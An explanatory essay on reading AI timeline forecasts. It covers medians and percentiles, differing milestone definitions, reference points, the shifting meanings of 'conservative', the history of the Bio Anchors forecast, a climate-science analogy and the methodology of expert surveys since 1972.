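# How to read a "conservative" AI forecast when the standard for conservative keeps moving

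## What an AI forecast states and what it is compared with

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually the ability to do most or all of the intellectual work that people now do. Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that can do almost everything a person can. Academic researchers, forecasting websites, AI companies and independent writers publish these estimates, and policymakers use them to judge how soon they need to prepare. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organization RAND, describes a shift in forecast dates over about five years from mid-century toward the near term, although some individual forecasters have at times moved their dates later.

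People sometimes call an AI forecast "conservative". To understand what they mean, a reader has to know what the forecast covers and which other forecasts it is being compared with.

### The four parts of a forecast

A complete forecast has a defined event, a probability distribution over when it might happen, the date the forecast was made, and the conditions under which the probabilities hold. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes timeline forecasts, includes all four. It says a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, meaning, roughly, that a company would rather rely on the AI alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. "Likely" is a loose probability, but the post gives a harder milestone a chance of between 35% and 65% of arriving before 2028. The post is dated November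 10, 2026, and its forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. A headline reading "superhuman AI in 2027" would give the year but omit the probability, the date of the forecast and the condition.

A forecast's vintage is the date on which someone makes it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, wrote in November 2020 that he saw something like a 50% chance of passing the "point of no return" by 2030. In November 2025 he was again saying "around 2030". The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists both statements. The year 2030 was ten years away when he made the first statement and five when he made the second, and in between he had moved his forecast down to 2027 and back up. The statements also concern different events, since a point of no return could come before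 or after AGI. A revision is the change between two vintages of a forecast of the same event, so the matching years don't show that Kokotajlo left his forecast unchanged.

Even professional forecasters can leave out the conditions on a forecast. In the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters conceded that they had not made clear whether their dates allowed for a government intervening to slow AI. Their supplementary materials implied that the dates did, but some of the forecasters had assumed the opposite. They decided to forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

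A forecast can change a good deal depending on whether it assumes that nobody slows development. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that some milestone arrives by the end of 2027 if there is no slowdown, and a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule 2027 out. The overall chance that the milestone arrives by then is 0.75 × 0.60, or 45%. The same view of the technology therefore puts the date by which the milestone is 50% likely before the end of 2027 if the forecast assumes no slowdown, and after it if the forecast includes that risk.

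### Medians, percentiles and the most likely year

Forecasters usually summarize a distribution by its percentiles. The 10th percentile is the date by which the forecaster gives a 10% chance that the milestone will have been reached. The median arrival date is the date by which that chance is 50%, and the 90th percentile is the date by which it is 90%.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland forecast when an "automated coder", an AI that could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company, would arrive. His 10th percentile was mid-2027, his median mid-2032 and his 90th percentile 2085. The median is five years after the 10th percentile but more than fifty years before the 90th. Most AI timelines are lopsided in this way, because an event that has not yet happened cannot happen in the past but can be delayed almost indefinitely.

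A median of 2032 is therefore not a prediction that the event will happen in 2032. Lifland thought it as likely as not that the automated coder would still be missing in the middle of that year, and he left a one-in-ten chance that it would still be missing in 2085. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), works through a similar case, Kokotajlo's distribution in early 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its median was 2030, and its 10th and 90th percentiles ran from 2027 to some year after 2050. Ord split the same distribution by US presidential term:

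| When the milestone arrives | Probability |
|---|---|
| Current term | 28% |
| Next term | 35% |
| The term after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

By Kokotajlo's own numbers, an official who planned only for the most likely term would be wrong almost two times in three. Ord notes that most people take a named year to be when they can start complaining that the event has not happened.

The mode of a forecast is its single most likely year. It usually falls before the median when the distribution has a long tail of late dates. In Kokotajlo's distribution the mode was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. A reader who mistakes the mode for the median will think the forecaster expects arrival sooner than he does.

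*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and quickly become far more capable than people. In November 2025 the team added a note to its front page to say that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Scott Alexander, one of the five authors, had said much the same at the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He wrote that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028, that other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and that readers might think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one that runs faster than about four in five of the futures they considered. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and, Alexander admitted, because changing it would have been annoying. Lifland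 gave a compatible account more than a year later on a podcast, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said that the scenario's dates had matched Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, and that at publication the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it.

When the AI Futures Project published a new model with later dates, *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and others compared the new model's output with the old most likely year, 2027. The group called this comparison wrong, but granted that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently. The same articles attributed the website's default forecast to Kokotajlo, though it used Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's own median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a shift of about two and a half years. Measuring from 2027 overstates that shift by a year.

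### Which event the date belongs to

Four milestones recur in the forecasts that policymakers are likely to meet. The table runs from the least demanding to the most.

| Milestone | Definition | What it adds to the one above |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the best human researchers working without AI | |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Every field of mental work, beyond AI research |
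| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Physical work, and a lower cost |
| Full automation of labor | Every occupation could be fully automated | Whole occupations instead of single tasks |

The order is more certain at the top of the table than at the bottom. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt places the superhuman AI researcher probably below top-expert-dominating AI. Cost aside, an AI that beats top experts at everything could also automate AI research, but it would first have to overcome every weakness relative to people, including in areas such as vision that a superhuman AI researcher might not need. HLMI is harder still because "every task" includes surgery and house wiring. It is doubtful that full automation of labor is harder than HLMI,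 since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. It comes last here because AI researchers, when asked, expect it much later.

The definition of a forecast milestone can also change while its name stays the same. In its December 2025 model, the AI Futures Project required a superhuman AI researcher only to match a company's best researchers. Its earlier definition required the AI to match thirty times as many of those researchers, each working thirty times as fast. A forecaster who kept the name but adopted the easier test would get an earlier date without learning anything new about AI.

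Two people can thus hold the same beliefs and still give different dates for "AGI". Around the start of 2026, Lifland forecast that AI would fully automate coding in mid-2032 and outdo top experts across the board in January 2035. If two people share those beliefs but one uses "AGI" for the first milestone and the other for the second, they will appear to disagree by two and a half years.

In survey questions, the gap can reach decades. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), report median forecasts of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labor, from researchers surveyed in the same weeks of October 2023. They find the 69-year gap surprising, since achieving HLMI would seem to mean having full automation of labor or being close to it, and they cannot explain it. The questions also differed in other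 ways. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption", and only the labor question came after a series of questions about particular jobs. Both questions were about feasibility, with instructions to ignore adoption, so neither date is a forecast of mass unemployment.

Other forecasters are predicting AI's effects on the world. Ord's threshold is AI that brings civilizational change, for instance by making half of all people permanently unemployable. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz lists further possibilities, including the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome and the time until AIs are visibly in charge. Someone who expects companies and governments to adopt AI slowly may forecast an early date for the capability and a late one for its effects.

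Forecasters still disagree after they settle on definitions. Sarma and colleagues find that even co-workers who share a background and have seen the same evidence often disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. But until the definitions match, nobody can tell how much of the gap between two forecasts is real disagreement.

### The forecasts that serve as a comparison

Evidence on AI timelines comes mainly from four kinds of source. In expert surveys, many AI researchers answer the same questions, as 2,778 did for Grace and her co-authors in 2023. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus combine volunteers' probabilities into a running estimate, and prediction markets do something similar with bets. Company statements come from the people building the technology. For example, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans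 at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Individual commentators, including Kokotajlo and Ord, publish their own estimates and often their reasoning.

A reference point is the forecast or group of forecasts against which someone calls another forecast conservative, central or aggressive. The choice of reference point can decide the label. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), three groups estimated when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert answered 2030. The median superforecaster, a person selected for an outstanding record on short-range and mostly geopolitical questions, answered 2028, and the median member of the public answered 2037. A forecast of 2030 therefore matches the expert median, but is two years later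 than the superforecaster median and seven years earlier than the public median. These comparisons differ only in the reference group, since the event and when the forecasts were made are the same.

Reference points also move with time. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner, who observed that before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, "short timelines" meant 10 to 20 years, while people with "long timelines" saw no sign of AGI arriving within 30 years, or perhaps even this century. By the time she wrote, many people with long timelines expected human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. Someone who has predicted 2040 since 2022 was among the early forecasters then and is among the late ones now, so "aggressive" was a fair description of the forecast in 2022 and "conservative" is a fair one today.

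## Finding out what "conservative" means in the forecast at hand

Writers on AI timelines use "conservative" in three senses, two of which can refer to opposite ends of the same distribution. A forecast can therefore be called conservative without giving a later date than other forecasts.

In the late-date sense, a conservative forecast puts the milestone later than most others do. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used the word this way in her 2020 forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* quotes her "most conservative plausible median" as about 2090 and her "most aggressive" one as about 2040.

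In the few-assumptions sense, a forecast is conservative if it rests on observed trends and few contestable premises, whatever date it gives. The writer Stefan Schubert (2026) uses this sense in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* when he describes people who distrust hunches and want solid evidence as epistemic conservatives.

Being conservative in the safety-margin sense means planning for AI to arrive early, because being unprepared is dangerous. Someone can be cautious in this way and still expect AI fairly late. Robert Wiblin, summarizing an interview with Toby Ord, reports that Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038. Ord still wants governments to hedge against early AI while also building institutions and treaties that may take many years.

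People can mean opposite things by "conservative" in an AI forecast. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, once wrote that he preferred to err on the conservative side in his AI estimates, by which he meant later dates. A reader replied that the conservative assumption should be a shorter timeline, since it leaves less time to prepare.

You can usually tell which sense an author intends by asking whether they would call the forecast more or less conservative if its date moved five years earlier. "Less" indicates the late-date sense and "more" the safety-margin sense. An author who answers "that depends on why it moved" is using the few-assumptions sense, because dropping a doubtful premise makes such a forecast more conservative whether the date moves earlier or later. If you can't ask the author, you can often tell from the mistake the text warns against, such as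 raising a false alarm or getting caught unprepared.

### Two conservative dates from one distribution

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives a median of 10 years for some milestone. The forecast is lognormal, meaning that the natural logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, and that curve has a standard deviation of 1. The 10th and 90th percentiles of a bell curve lie 1.28 standard deviations below and above its center, so the 10th percentile of the wait is 10 × e^(−1.28), or about 2.8 years, and the 90th is 10 × e^(1.28), or about 36 years.

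| Standard deviation of the logarithm | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 years (2029) | 10 years (end of 2036) | 36 years (2063) |
| 1.5 | 1.5 years (2028) | 10 years (end of 2036) | 68 years (2095) |

Two people can accept the same AI forecast and still call dates 34 years apart conservative. Someone who wants to avoid announcing AI too soon can choose 2063, because the forecaster is 90% confident that the milestone will have arrived by then. An emergency planner can choose 2029, because preparations finished by that date have only a one-in-ten chance of coming too late.

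The few-assumptions sense doesn't select either date, but it can affect both. A forecaster who trusts fewer premises will usually be less certain. In the second row of the table, where uncertainty increases but the median stays the same, the late date is 32 years later and the early date is more than a year earlier. Admitting ignorance is therefore no reason to prepare later. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander calls the belief that people can go on assuming nothing unusual will happen if a forecast might be wrong the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy".

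### Bio Anchors, from central to conservative

The history of Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors, shows how a forecast's label can change while its date stays the same. Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. She had no direct way to know, so she used several biological comparisons, including the computation a human brain performs and the far larger amount that all animal brains performed over evolutionary history. She then projected how much computation a developer could afford each year, given trends in spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress (improvements that let developers get the same result from less computation). The forecast date was the first year in which a developer could afford the required amount.

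Cotra's median was about 2052. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her other probabilities as 10% by 2031 and almost 80% by 2100. Strictly, these dates are for when training transformative AI becomes affordable. On AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra explained that she was using affordability as a proxy for arrival, and that there were reasons to expect transformative AI both sooner and later than that.

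Even then, whether 2052 was early or late depended on the reference point. It was close to what AI researchers said. In Cold Takes' *Where AI forecasting stands today*, Karnofsky put the 50% mark at about 2055 for Bio Anchors and about 2060 for an expert survey. Among formal models, 2052 was on the early side. One approach reviewed by the research group Epoch AI relied on general base rates and had a median beyond 2100. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, however, thought Cotra's date was too late.

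As other forecasts moved earlier, a date in the 2050s began to look late to almost everyone in the debate. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes the researcher Ege Erdil, whose median was 2055 to 2060, as representing the "long timelines" or "conservative" view. Erdil was forecasting a different event, US economic growth above 5% a year, but his dates would have been unremarkable a few years before. By 2026 Alexander was writing that a timeline centered on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible" and that current views ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

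Cotra's forecast moved too. *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan ...*, a summary of an interview from February 2026, gives her most recent date in the table.

| When Cotra made the forecast | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Training a transformative model becomes affordable | Median about 2052 |
| 2022 | Transformative AI, with a lower bar | Median about 2040 |
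| January 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 5% chance by the end of 2026 |
| February 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | Early 2030s |

The change between 2020 and 2022 was only partly a revision, because the event being forecast also changed. In 2020 Cotra had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does. Two years later she thought a model that could automate most machine-learning research would be enough, since it would speed up the rest. She also corrected her starting figure for how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, which had been too low by a factor of nearly ten.

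Alexander attributes most of the original forecast's lateness to one input, algorithmic progress. Cotra, who said she had spent the least time on this part of the model, relied mainly on a single study of image classifiers. In that study, the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of roughly 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, about 30% a year, partly because researchers could optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not yet for a transformative model. Epoch AI later estimated 200% a year. Her cautious adjustment therefore made the error worse, but the study's unadjusted figure would also have been far too low.

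Differences in annual growth compound quickly. Cotra's inputs implied that effective computation (the amount available multiplied by the efficiency of its use) would grow 3.6-fold a year, but the later data put the growth at 10.7-fold. After five years, the higher rate gives more than 200 times as much effective computation as the lower one. With the later numbers, an updated version of the model by the researcher Tom Davidson gives a date of about 2030.

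A forecast can also come to be called conservative within weeks. In a 2026 post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that predictions she had posted there that January "already feel much too conservative". They concerned the time horizon measured by METR, an AI evaluation organization where she now works. The time horizon is the length of software task, in skilled human time, that a model completes about half the time. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and in January she had forecast 24 hours, allowing for some acceleration. Then in February METR measured a single new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and she raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100. She had made the January forecast with few assumptions, by extending a trend, but she was now calling it conservative because the date looked too late.

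### Schubert's argument that caution now favors shorter timelines

In an essay published in May 2026, Schubert tries to separate the few-assumptions sense of "conservative" from the late-date sense. He grants that long timelines may have been the cautious view five or ten years earlier, when forecasts depended on intuition or theory. He finds Bio Anchors unsatisfying because its comparison between brains and AI training is open to dispute and its dates moved by decades depending on the parameters chosen. He then argues that things have changed.

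1. People who are cautious about evidence should prefer observed trends to hunches and fragile chains of theory.
2. AI capability now shows such a trend. By Schubert's account, METR's time horizon was doubling every three months.
3. AI revenue shows one too, and it takes even less theory to interpret, because customers are paying for something they use.
4. These trends deserve more weight than surveys in which economists expect only modest effects from AI.
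5. Very long timelines require the growth to slow dramatically, so the people who hold them carry the burden of proof.

He concedes that METR's tasks are unusually well defined, that new technical obstacles could appear and that governments could step in. But he claims that betting on a break in the trend is no longer the conservative position.

Yarrow Bouchard, replying on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected most strongly to the idea that extending a trend takes no theory. Bouchard wrote that extrapolation without an account of what drives a trend and whether that cause will last "is not empiricism! It is mysticism!" Someone who looked only at an accelerating car's speedometer would predict that the car will eventually pass the speed of light, and nobody forecasts share prices by extending last year's chart.

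Bouchard is right that an extrapolation tacitly assumes that whatever produced the trend will continue. The comparison with shares is weaker, because a share price already includes what traders expect, which makes its past rise a poor guide to its future. A measure of what AI can do doesn't include expectations in this way. Alexander also offers a causal explanation, crediting the improvement since 2020 to growing computation and more efficient use of it. But a forecaster who relies on that explanation has to say how long companies can keep building data centers and finding better algorithms, which requires contestable premises of the kind Schubert hoped to avoid. Anyone who expects the trend to stop in a particular decade needs premises about the same things.

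Bouchard also disputed the capability measure, citing critics of METR's method. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two longtime AI researchers, called it misguided to use METR's graph to predict future AI, and the research writer Nathan Witkin said people should learn nothing from it. Another commenter, Matrice Jacobine, answered that other organizations had found doubling times of about four months on very different tasks. When Bouchard pointed out that one of these organizations had used METR's method, Jacobine replied that the tasks and the human comparison group were different. Those differences do address some of the possible faults.

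Cotra reports that METR's measure used few long tasks and often relied on guesses instead of measured human completion times. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans about 3.6 doublings, or 11 months of progress at Schubert's rate, so an error of that size in the starting level can shift a forecast by about a year but can't turn a short timeline into a very long one. A larger risk is that skill at tidy software tasks does not carry over to the messier work that most jobs involve. Measuring the same tasks more exactly would not remove that risk.

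If the trend continues, Schubert understated what it implies. He wrote that AI might be doing month-long tasks "within a few years", but a commenter, Josh Thorsteinson, calculated that going from 16 hours to a working month of 160 hours takes 3.3 doublings, or about ten months at the rate Schubert cited.

Revenue is the weakest part of the argument. Schubert's reply to talk of a bubble is fair, since a bubble is more plausible in company valuations than in what people pay for tools they use every day. But Bouchard's other explanation, that narrow AI could earn a great deal of money without leading to AGI, is harder to dismiss. A commenter named JoshYou pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had tripled in a single quarter of 2026 and called this strongly suggestive, but agreed that it did not prove transformative AI was imminent. Revenue is good evidence for a forecast of AI's share of the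 economy, but much weaker evidence for a forecast of when machines will match people at everything.

That leaves the burden of proof. Schubert is persuasive against people who dismiss short timelines as speculation, and against anyone who is confident of a very late date but gives no reason for a slowdown. His argument doesn't support any particular early date, because the step from software tasks to all human work is still an assumption. It also doesn't affect the use of "conservative" to mean a late date. A median of 2055 is later than most current forecasts, so it is accurate to call it conservative in that sense, as long as nobody takes the word to mean that the forecast is also better supported.

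### When scientific caution errs in one direction

Climate scientists have been publishing projections for long enough that we can compare them with what happened. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) does this for several projections by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body that assesses climate research for governments. Where the projections missed, they had mostly been too mild. In 2001 the panel projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimeters a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimeters a year. Arctic summer sea ice in 2007 fell well below the panel's worst case. Temperature rose about as fast as projected.

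Brysse and colleagues suggest that scientists err "on the side of least drama", asking for more evidence before accepting an alarming conclusion than a reassuring one. They think this happens because scientists judge each other's work partly by its restraint, and because a false alarm damages a reputation more than a missed danger does. In February 1992, for example, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said the agency would not put out another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse and colleagues that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios had been worse than the figures in the IPCC's reports.

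The example closest to AI forecasting concerns the polar ice sheets. When the IPCC wrote its 2007 report, it knew that existing models handled rapid ice flow badly. It assumed that the flow would stay roughly as it was and published a range of 0.18 to 0.59 meters of sea-level rise by 2100. Soon afterward, individual scientists produced estimates as high as two meters. The panel's choice was conservative in the few-assumptions sense, since it left out a process that nobody could model well, but leaving out a change has the same numerical effect as forecasting that the change will be zero. Bio Anchors similarly made no allowance for AI speeding up AI research. When Davidson added a term for this in 2023, the median moved from 2053 to 2043.

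A low estimate of this kind can mislead a planner who assumes that "conservative" means safe. Brysse and colleagues contrast such estimates with the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of full certainty should not delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Someone building a sea wall needs to know how high the sea might rise, and can't learn that from the top of the scientists' range if they have left out the worst process.

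The evidence for a one-sided bias is suggestive but limited. It covers a handful of quantities, and Brysse and colleagues acknowledge other explanations, such as models lagging behind a system that changes nonlinearly. They also report that the IPCC's first assessment erred in the other direction, overestimating both warming and sea-level rise. After a wider study, Oreskes and two co-authors repeated the main finding in Scientific American's *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*, but judged the assessments sound overall. Other climate scientists reject stronger versions of the claim. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, Alexis Berg of Harvard says that the field has made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s.

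The comparison with AI is looser still. Climate scientists can check a projection against a thermometer or a tide gauge, but AI has no equally direct measure of progress toward a transformative system. Karnofsky noted in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* that many experts have worked on climate models over decades, while the method behind Bio Anchors had little history. The social pressure may differ too. Brysse and colleagues knew of no case, comparable to the ozone episode, in which environmentalists attacked scientists for being too undramatic. Cotra, by contrast, wrote in 2022 that she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and very little criticism that they were too short. An AI forecaster who gives in to that kind of pressure will predict an earlier date, so an analyst can't correct a cautious AI forecast by taking a few years off it.

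## Comparing the forecast with expert surveys since 1972

When people call an AI forecast conservative because its date is late, they are often comparing it with surveys of AI researchers. But a forecast can be later than one expert median and decades earlier than another from the same survey.

*AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list that the research group AI Impacts last updated in January 2024, covers 20 surveys. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, ran the oldest in 1972. A few small polls followed in the 2000s, including William Bainbridge's poll of contributors to technology reports and one at AGI-09, a conference on AGI. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reported a poll of four groups conducted in 2012 and 2013. AI Impacts then ran its own series of surveys under Katja Grace in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a similar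 survey in 2019 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

The table gives the main results. Where a survey had several questions, the sample size is for the one about human-level AI. The last column is the median date minus the year of the survey.

| Vintage | Who answered | What the question described | Median | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972, Michie | 67 computer scientists in or near AI | A computing system with intelligence at adult human level | 2022 | 50 |
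| 2005, Bainbridge | 26 technology experts, few of them in AI | Machines functionally equivalent to the human brain | 2085 | 80 |
| 2009, AGI-09 | 21 conference attendees | Passing the Turing test | 2040 | 31 |
| 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom | 170 people in four groups | Machines that do most human professions at least as well as a typical human | 2040–2050 | 27–38 |
| 2016, Grace and colleagues | 352 authors from two machine-learning conferences | HLMI | 2061 | 45 |
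| 2019, Zhang and colleagues | 296 authors from the same two conferences | Machines that do every or almost every task people do now | 2059 | 40 |
| 2022, Grace and colleagues | 461 authors from the same two conferences | HLMI | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023, Grace and colleagues | 1,714 authors from six conferences and journals | HLMI | 2047 | 24 |

The dates have moved both later and earlier. Medians of about 2040 were common around 2012, medians near 2060 were typical from 2016 to 2022, and the 2023 survey gave an earlier date of 2047. The most distant 50% date on AI Impacts' list, 2074, comes from a 2018 survey of 164 people by Ross Gruetzemacher. Fewer than a third of Michie's respondents expected human-level AI by 1992, and AI Impacts notes that this conflicts with the usual story that early AI predictions were wildly optimistic.

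The expected wait can also change when the forecast date barely moves. Between 2016 and 2022, the median HLMI forecast moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060, but six years had passed, so the wait researchers expected fell by about seven years.

### How AI Impacts arrives at one date

Each respondent to the AI Impacts surveys gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half answer a fixed-probabilities question, giving the number of years until they think the chance of HLMI will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half answer a fixed-years question, giving the chance that HLMI will arrive within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

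Grace and colleagues then fit a curve to each person's three points. They use the gamma distribution, whose cumulative curve starts at zero today and rises toward 100%. Two numbers, a shape and a scale, determine the whole curve, so it usually can't pass through all three points exactly. Writing Fᵢ(t) for the probability that respondent i's curve gives to HLMI within t years, the aggregate for n respondents is the average height of their curves:

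F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The published median is the year in which this average reaches 50%, which can differ from the date given by the middle respondent. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, so the aggregate median is 2047, although two of the three think HLMI will probably not have arrived by then. Müller and Bostrom reported the median of the respondents' own estimates, so their survey and the AI Impacts series differ in the statistic as well as the sample.

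Averaging also gives a minority a lot of influence over the late end of the distribution. If one respondent in ten thought HLMI would take a thousand years, the aggregate could not reach 90% in this century or the next unless the other nine were all certain HLMI would arrive by then. The 90% date in the 2023 survey, 2186, is therefore not necessarily the date by which a typical researcher is 90% confident HLMI will exist.

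Tom Adamczewski examined these choices in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* He proposed four changes and rated the effect of each and his confidence that it was an improvement.

| Proposed change | Effect | Confidence that it is an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Show the range of individual responses | High, on how people understand the result | Very high |
| Combine the answers on HLMI and on full automation of labor | High, on how people understand the result | Moderate |
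| Take the median of respondents' probabilities instead of the mean | High, on the numbers | Very low |
| Fit more flexible curves | Minimal, on the numbers | High |

The gamma curve has little effect on the result, though it looks like the most arbitrary step. Switching from the mean to the median has a large effect, but Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median would be better. His reanalysis shows that 2047 depends partly on how the experts' answers are combined, since an equally defensible method would give a noticeably different date. It doesn't show which date is more accurate.

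Published figures for the 2016 median differ slightly, but the overall pattern is the same either way. Some sources give 2058, while Grace and colleagues give 2061. The difference may come from reprocessing the same answers, since the group first published the 2022 median as 2059 and later revised it to 2060 after small changes to its code and data cleaning.

### Which changes were revisions

A change between two surveys is a revision only if both were about the same event, and it is easier to interpret if the same people, or the same kind of people, answered both.

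The move from the 2040s to 2061 fails on both counts. The largest of Müller and Bostrom's four groups, with 72 of the 170 respondents, came from an AGI conference and had a median of 2040. The median was 2048 among attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 among members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence. AI Impacts offers two reasons to expect early dates from AGI researchers: people who are optimistic about a project are more likely to join it, and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take. It adds that AGI researchers may know the most about the problem.

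The 2013 and 2016 surveys also asked about different events. A machine that does most professions as well as a typical person is much less demanding than one that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so the dates could have jumped between the surveys without any researcher changing their mind. In 2011 and 2012, Alexander Kruel asked 37 people, about half of them in AGI research, when AI would be roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. This even less demanding definition produced an even earlier median of 2035.

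Even within one survey, the median forecast can differ by more than 20 years depending on who answers. In 2017 Toby Walsh asked several groups the same questions. The median answer was 2061 among AI experts, 2065 among robotics experts and 2039 among non-experts. A forecast of 2050 would have been early compared with the experts' medians but late compared with the non-experts'.

The comparison is much better from 2016 on. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of its questions as identical to those in the two earlier rounds. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also drew on the same two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, so it is fair to say that opinion in that part of the field barely moved between them.

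Researchers as a group expected HLMI sooner in 2023 than in 2022, when the median was 13 years longer. AI Impacts also changed the sample in 2023, inviting authors from six venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found no notable effect on opinion. The form of the question can't explain the drop either. In 2023 the fixed-probabilities group gave a median of 17 years and the fixed-years group gave 34. Since AI Impacts assigned people to the two groups at random, the wording must have caused most of that gap. But even 34 years was shorter than the 37 years that the two groups combined had given in 2022.

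Other parts of their forecast moved less, though. The 10% date for HLMI moved from 2029 to 2027, and forecasts for the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys moved earlier by an average of one year. The 10% date had been 2025 in the 2016 survey, so between 2016 and 2023 the median moved earlier while the 10% date, which matters more for emergency planning, moved later.

These surveys also follow a field rather than a fixed set of people. Half of the 2023 respondents had spent five years or less in the area of AI where they had worked longest, so many of them could not have been in the 2016 sample. Some of the change since 2016 may come from newcomers who expect faster progress rather than from researchers changing their minds. Turnover explains the drop from 2022 to 2023 less well, because newcomers had only a year to change the makeup of the field.

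Zhang and her colleagues came closest to directly testing whether individuals revise their forecasts. In 2019 they resurveyed people who had answered in 2016 and found that this group's aggregate 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change was not statistically significant, so it is poor evidence that researchers had become more pessimistic, but it does count against assuming that experts steadily shortened their timelines throughout the deep-learning boom. The 296 researchers in the main 2019 sample gave about the same date as the 2016 sample had, so the size of the change depends on which group an analyst uses.

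### The gap between tasks and occupations

In each of their 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace and colleagues found that the median date for full automation of labor was more than sixty years later than the median date for HLMI. In 2023 the gap was 69 years, about five times as large as the well-known drop in the HLMI median.

Researchers' median forecasts on both questions moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. The median for full automation of labor moved 48 years, from 2164 to 2116. Among people who saw the fixed-probabilities form, the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance was about one in 200. The median dates from the two questions were still two generations apart for the event.

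Besides the differences between the questions, Grace and colleagues suggest that researchers may think of physical work when they consider occupations but not when they consider tasks. Despite the instructions, some may also be predicting when employers will actually replace people. At the end of the job questions, which come first, each researcher names an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, and the most common category was computer and mathematical work.

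Adamczewski proposes combining the two sets of answers, which treats them as two measurements of roughly the same thing. One distribution reaches 50% in 2047 and the other in 2116, so their average must reach 50% somewhere in between, later than the date journalists usually quote. Averaging is reasonable if respondents are confused about a single event. But if they really believe that occupations include something more than tasks, it would produce a date for an event that nobody was asked about.

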